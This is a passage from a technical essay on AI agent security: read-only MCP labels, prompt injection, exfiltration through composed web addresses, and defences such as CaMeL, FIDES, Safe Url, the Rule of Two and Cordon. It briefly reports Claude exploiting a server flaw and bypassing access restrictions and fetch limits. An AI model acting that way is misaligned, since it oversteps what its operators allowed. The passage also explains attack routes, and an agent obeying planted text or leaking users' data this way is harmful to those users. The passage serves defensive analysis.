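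Google had tried to avoid dangerous links by making the accelerator skip any address that contained a question mark, because it assumed that links that perform a function usually have one. Marissa Mayer, who ran Google's consumer web products, conceded that this assumption might be wrong and said the company would redesign the program if so. Like the database servers' text checks, the rule used the form of a request to predict its effect. An address without a question mark can still carry private data or delete an account, and these two kinds of harm call for different rules about addresses.

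The companies disagreed about whose fault it was. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, accepted that a deletion should technically use a button instead of a link, but argued that Google had to deal with the web as it was, where many sites didn't follow the standards. Willison added that the HTTP standard of the time said only that a fetch "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and in the IETF's vocabulary those words allow exceptions. 37signals would be responsible under the definition of a safe method. That may be fair, but it didn't protect the customers, who hadn't chosen the links or the rule for following them.

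The accelerator also showed users pages with other people's user names at as many as five sites. Google's servers kept copies of pages to deliver them faster, and Mayer said these sites had set their caching headers incorrectly. Mayer added that a person who saw someone else's page was not logged in as that user and couldn't act as them. Google stopped caching pages from those sites. Another user, a web programmer, was repeatedly signed out of his email. He believed the accelerator was following the "sign out" link as soon as he signed in.

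An agent that explores websites on its own faces the same problem. It could avoid links that look like actions, as Google's program did, but it would be guessing from similar evidence.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

A single write in a server's read-only mode is enough to show that an approval system can't treat that version of the mode as a guarantee against writes. Estimating how often such modes fail is much harder.

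Two searches for flaws found very different rates. Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, examined 19 SQL servers described as read-only and found flaws in 18 (95%), each within half an hour. Akamai reviewed about 300 servers and reported flaws in three (about 1%).

The difference is weak evidence about the servers' quality, because the searches differed in scope and method. Hildebrand tested only SQL servers advertised as read-only, one by one. Akamai ran an automated tool on official servers of every kind, many of which presumably have no database behind them. It considers the three it described to be samples of a broader problem, so its count is not an upper limit.

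Hildebrand's result is more relevant to read-only modes. If his 19 servers were a random sample, the share of such servers with flaws would very probably be above 70%. But his summary of the talk doesn't explain how he chose them, and someone preparing a demonstration might well pick servers that look weak. Even so, finding 18 flawed servers suggests that the problem isn't confined to one or two careless developers.

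Whether a flaw in a server harms users also depends on the permissions of the account behind it, as AWS's bulletins show, and on whether an attacker ever gets text in front of the agent. Most of the evidence here comes from researchers who tested software. The Web Accelerator is the exception, since 37signals heard about it from customers who had already lost something.

Published advisories are a poor way to compare vendors. Anthropic and AWS appear several times because they accept reports, fix flaws and publish the results. A vendor that does none of this has no advisories, and its users may be worse off. Alibaba's decision became public only because Akamai wrote about it.

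Companies' reports about their own agents can leave out the same information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a server flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and bypassing access restrictions and fetch limits, but doesn't define any of these categories by a read-only label. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed, or what share of runs were affected. To estimate how often read-only modes fail, researchers would need to know how many calls ran in such a mode and how many of those went wrong. A collection of advisories contains only some of the failures.

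## Which classification schemes hold up against an attacker

In the schemes that hold up best against an attacker, neither the model nor the tool's provider assigns an action's class, and software outside the model enforces it. Each of these schemes still covers only some observers, and most also block harmless calls.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Who assigns the class | What enforces it | Observers it covers |
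|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider label | A tool | The tool's provider | Nothing, unless a client acts on it | Unspecified |
| Permissions on a resource | Operations on that resource | The resource's owner | The resource itself | People who rely on the stored data |
| Network block | Connections | Whoever runs the agent | The operating system or a proxy | Everyone beyond the block |
| Public-address check | One exact web address | An independent index of the web | The agent's software | The site, for the text of the address only |
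| Information-flow tracking | Each piece of data and each call that uses it | Whoever writes the labels and policies | A program between the model and its tools | Recipients of the agent's calls |
| Session rule | A whole session | The agent's developer | Limits on the session, or a person | Outsiders who might receive private data |
| Staged effects | All the pending effects of a task | The system's policies | A program that holds effects back | Outsiders, until the program releases the effects |

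### Labels that a provider doesn't write

The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that an annotation is a contract, not a hint, if it is useful only when true, and that it then belongs in the software that grants permissions or runs the tools. A client that skips a confirmation prompt because of readOnlyHint is treating a hint as a contract. That is reasonable when the client's owner also runs the server, but if a stranger runs it, an attacker may have written the annotation.

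*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents that extend themselves, gives a tool's provider no say in the tool's risk tier. The system assigns the tier based on the riskiest kind of effect the tool can have. A tool that reads files only in the agent's own folders gets the lowest tier. One that can read files anywhere else gets the highest, the same tier as a tool with irreversible effects. But it is hard to work out what effects a tool can have when it runs on another company's server.

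A single class per tool is also too crude for a tool that accepts any database query. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes starting with the class that fits the tool's broadest effect and lowering it only when a call's arguments match a narrow, approved form. Anything unforeseen keeps the cautious class. The failed SQL checks often let unforeseen queries through. The paper warns that a query beginning with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, may not be read-only, because it can call functions that do more than read. Its tests cover only simple queries and previews of file changes.

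### Database permissions and network blocks

A database role without write access protects the stored data from changes no matter what planted text causes the model to attempt, but it doesn't keep the rows the agent reads private.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Permission to read the records doesn't cover sending them to an outside service for processing, sharing the draft with a second agent, or delivering the finished report. Each of those steps needs its own permission.

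Blocking the network protects against outside observers much more completely. An agent with no route out can open private files without revealing anything about them to a website. The block also applies to tools with deceptive or poor descriptions. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that can catch actions a check on tool calls would miss, by intercepting a browser's requests or confining an MCP server's process. Such confinement could have stopped the supposedly local PDF converter from uploading its users' files.

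If the agent's model runs on a remote service, though, the block needs an exception for that service, whose operator will see any text the agent sends to the model. The block also stops the agent from looking up a clinic's Saturday hours.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

OpenAI gives two reasons why letting an agent visit only trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead somewhere else. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, which can teach people to click through warnings.

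The check that the company described in January 2026 tests the exact address instead of the site. A crawler, the kind of program search engines use to find pages, keeps an index of addresses on the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically fetches an address, the software looks it up in this index. If the address is there, the fetch goes ahead. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from their conversation.

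The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently of any conversation is much less likely to contain a secret from one. The clinic's page of opening hours is probably in the index, but the same address with a sentence from the user's mailbox attached almost certainly isn't. An address ending in "day=saturday" might also be missing, and the user would then get a needless warning. Like Lucassen's effect system, the check errs toward caution when it can't confirm that something is safe, but it relies on likelihood rather than proof.

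OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't "quietly" leak user-specific data through the address itself. The user can still approve a leak. The company says the check doesn't ensure that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every sense. Because the guarantee covers only the address, the clinic still learns that someone requested its page, and when.

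OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and reports that it covers page visits in the company's Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. Safe Url is a second line of defence behind the model's training, which makes the model refuse in most of the attacks the company knows of. However, one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. Neither post reports how often the check misses a leak or raises a false alarm.

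### CaMeL and FIDES

The address check uses where else an address appears to infer that it is harmless. Information-flow tracking instead labels data when the agent reads it and keeps the labels attached as the agent works.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how a system from Google DeepMind does this with two language models:

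1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but no untrusted text, writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which sources.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks those sources against a policy.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The policy always allows the agent to read the email. But a stranger may have written it, so the interpreter treats the extracted address as untrusted. It sends the reminder without asking the user only if the address is already trusted under her policies. Planted text might make the quarantined model extract the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program or change the policy.

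CaMeL can let a local read run without asking for approval because the data stays labelled after the read and CaMeL checks it before it leaves the system. This is a better reason than assuming that reads are harmless.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter labels:

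readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Under FIDES's two main rules, a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, goes ahead only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to make it, and data may be sent only if every recipient may read it.

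In the clinic example, the clinic's web administrator isn't a permitted reader of a private email, so the second rule would block a web address containing a line from that email. FIDES normally labels the user's own request trusted and public, so by default telling the clinic what she asked about doesn't count as a leak, though she might consider it one if her question named an illness.

Once a model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is also labeled untrusted, because it might reflect that email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can't see. If the planner needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, a quarantined model can read the email and answer only yes or no. A policy may accept that answer for planning because the untrusted text has contributed at most one bit.

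Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks in a separate test. The researchers excluded attacks they thought AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successes, including all three it recorded against FIDES with policy checks.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
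|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with the basic agent, but they made the agents less useful. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness, and it recovers more with a better planner. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

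The zeros depend on correct labels, and the experiment made the labels easy to get right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so none of those attacks could come through a field marked as trusted. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would use.

CaMeL's results show the same trade-off. *AgentSys* (2026) found that with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from 30.66% to zero but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate from CaMeL's original evaluation. GPT-4o-mini's small size may explain part of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can write correct plans. The policies matter as much as the two-model design. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026),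 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in those tests.

Some attacks in the benchmark are hard to rule out with labels. In one task, the user asks the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, but an attacker has written those instructions. Because the user has chosen to trust the document, the labels can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the same few cases remain unresolved in four independent systems, and argues that these cases mark a limit of information-flow defences in general. CaMeL's designers excluded the payment case from the attacks the system is meant to stop.

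FIDES also guarantees something weaker than noninterference. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on stored data, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two versions of the data look the same to the observer. The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

The formula holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from which calls the agent chose or their order. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and network packet length from their model. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would mostly mean forbidding any call an outsider can observe after any call that may read private data. For example, an agent that had opened the user's mailbox could no longer fetch web pages. The MCP maintainers' compromise of blocking open-world tools once a session has touched private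 data is close to this rule.

CaMeL's strict mode tracks some of these indirect flows. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode and none against its strict mode. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL still does not cover timing.

Both systems also trust the tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits CaMeL with fully controlling where instructions and data come from, but not with ensuring that a tool does only what it is declared to do. A file converter declared as local could upload the file even though the file's labels were correct and the policy allowed the call. Only a control around the tool itself, such as a network block, would stop the upload.

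### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tracking every value requires building a dedicated system and writing policies for it. Session rules take much less work because they treat everything in a session as mixed together.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people who combine tools from different sources never to give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. He counts any tool that can make an HTTP request as a way to communicate, because it can pass data to an attacker by calling a service, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. As an example of how easily the three combine, he cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read strangers' public comments, read private code and publish proposed changes.

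Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also includes changes that send no data out.

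An agent with access to the user's mailbox that fetches the clinic's page has all three properties. Meta's example of removing one is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows private details about its user. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant may visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself. The assistant still sends requests to outside sites, but under the rule these requests no longer count as property C. OpenAI uses a similar restriction. How well this works depends on which sources count as trusted, as Anthropic learned when its fetch tool accepted links from pages it had already fetched.

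The properties can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could research something on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Nothing it read online could then cause it to send internal data out.

In a correction to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. He conceded that an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures and acknowledges that a design can follow it and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

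### When an effect becomes visible

A program can also hold back an agent's effects and decide later whether outsiders should see them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as a transaction, like a bank transfer that either completes or leaves no trace. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The system also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end it checks everything together, then either makes the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

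In their example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when the system traces the message back through the summary to the key. More generally, Chen and colleagues say that if a mechanism gets the same information from a harmful history and a harmless one, it can't reliably decide which to allow. A mechanism that receives only a tool's name and its readOnlyHint usually can't distinguish the two.

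The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it too late in five, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, and they built simplified versions of the other defences themselves. Cordon seems to interfere little with ordinary work. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, an agent using it did about as well as one without it.

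Cordon's guarantees apply only to effects that pass through it and that it can observe. Cordon doesn't claim to prove noninterference. External reads are also a difficulty. Cordon counts a network request as an effect, but an agent that needs a web page for its next step can't leave the request in the outbox until the task ends. The agent must either send the request early or work without the page.

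Trofimov and Novikov describe the same dilemma for an agent that negotiates on a user's behalf, since it can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer. Their effect-history model separates what happened in the world from the information the agent's software has about it, and lists eight types of failure. For example, the software may repeat a payment because it never received confirmation of the first, or cancel a trip and be left with a non-refundable ticket.

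The last of the eight, phantom compensation, explains why undoing an effect doesn't undo everything that followed from it. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier sees it and orders materials, and then the agent withdraws the offer. The materials are still on their way. The agent's software can reverse only effects that it produced, and the supplier placed this order. The software may have no record of the order, and the supplier never agreed to any way of reversing it. The software can dependably control only whether and when the supplier sees the offer.

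Disclosure is a hard case of this because the outsider's action is to learn something. If the agent sends a line of private mail to the clinic, the clinic might later delete the log entry, but its administrator may already have read the line. *L3M* says that its undo function can restore an agent's own state but can't take back what the world has seen. Trofimov and Novikov found nothing in MCP's annotations that describes who can observe an effect before it is final.

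Their model assumes that tools are described correctly, and it leaves out security violations and problems with reads. It treats a read-only price quote as a way to get information without causing an effect. That works for keeping bookings consistent, but the company supplying the quote still learns what the customer is thinking of buying.

### Security schemes and impact measures compared

Reversibility is close to what impact measures from alignment research are designed to capture. The table applies both traditions to five actions. The assumed impact measure compares each action with doing nothing and covers the state of files, accounts and services, but not what the agent or anyone else knows.

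| Action | Security schemes | Impact measures | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a local file | Allow it, but restrict where the contents can go later | About zero | On the read, but only security restricts later calls |
| Fetch a known public page | Allow the address, but treat the page as untrusted | About zero, apart from a log entry | Mostly |
| Fetch an address the agent composed | Ask or block if the address may contain private data | About zero, as for any other fetch | No |
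| Query a database under a restricted role | Allow it, because the role can't write, but restrict where the rows can go | About zero | On the query, but only security restricts later calls |
| Wait | Usually nothing to check | Zero by definition | Yes, but both can miss the harm of a delay |

Security schemes and impact measures differ most clearly on the composed address. Security schemes treat it as dangerous because of what the recipient may learn, even if nothing else ever changes. Impact measures score later differences in the world or in the agent's options, so they barely distinguish the two fetches. If an agent deletes its user's only copy of a file on a private disk, an impact measure would give the deletion a high score, but a rule that covers only secrecy would allow it.

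In the effect-history model, waiting creates no new kind of error. But the model excludes failures to finish, and Trofimov and Novikov point out that waiting leaves the matter unresolved. For example, an agent that waits too long to confirm an appointment may lose the appointment.

Impact measures and noninterference both compare what happened with something that didn't. Qu and colleagues make a comparison of this kind for an agent's judgement. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and δ is planted text that shouldn't affect the right answer, they require

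*J*(*q*, *d* with δ added) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

The baseline here is the decision the agent would have made without the attacker's text. That suits an approval system under attack better than a baseline of doing nothing, because users rarely want the agent to do nothing. Qu and colleagues found no existing system that fully enforces this baseline.

### Could an impact penalty work as a classifier?

An approval system could calculate an impact penalty for each proposed call and ask the user about any call above a threshold. To hold up against an attacker, the baseline (what would normally happen next) would have to come from someone the user trusts and from outside the text the agent reads. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for permissions, where a document may supply facts for a decision without gaining any authority over it. The agent could reasonably get the clinic's hours from a web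 page, but the approval system shouldn't take its baseline from one.

Even with a trustworthy baseline, a classification scheme may miss disclosure. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of attacks on agents, gives its lowest level to all 14 read-only tools in a simulated office because they are reversible and local. It counts disclosure when a call sends something to an outsider, and it ranks sharing a file above deleting one. But every tool in that office that reaches outsiders is a write, so the paper doesn't grade a read that reaches them, such as a page fetch. *Can You Undo It?* records disclosure in an optional field alongside the reversibility class. This is sensible because a single scale can't show that an action is easy to undo on the user's side but impossible to undo on the recipient's.

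An impact measure would count disclosure only if its designer specified which facts are private and who may learn them. FIDES keeps the same information in its labels and uses it more directly.

A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, whereas a read-only database role blocks a write however useful it would be. The penalty therefore seems more useful as an extra check on writes than as a test of whether an external read is safe.

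### The case for coarse labels

Clients still have reason to use labels such as readOnlyHint, because an approval system that asked about every doubtful call would soon tire its users and stop protecting them. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its unsolved problems, and Willison adds that even a security researcher, Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing message when he was tired from jet lag. Software makers are already moving away from constant prompts. In 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

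Coarse labels are easy to write and act on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers want each annotation to change something a client does, and they have deliberately kept the list short. A finer vocabulary might describe risks better but leave clients unsure how to respond. The maintainers also point out that a company running its own MCP servers has good reason to trust the labels on those servers and can base policy on them. An attacker who can rewrite those labels has probably already broken into the server.

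Tallam and Miller propose a similar division for CaMeL but don't test it. They suggest a light check for reads of public or openly shared data, a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and full checks for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The best evidence is Shavit's audit, where exempting local reads did not let more harmful actions through, but exempting the web fetch did. A local read can therefore safely skip the prompt if a trusted provider labeled it and something else controls what the agent can send out afterwards.
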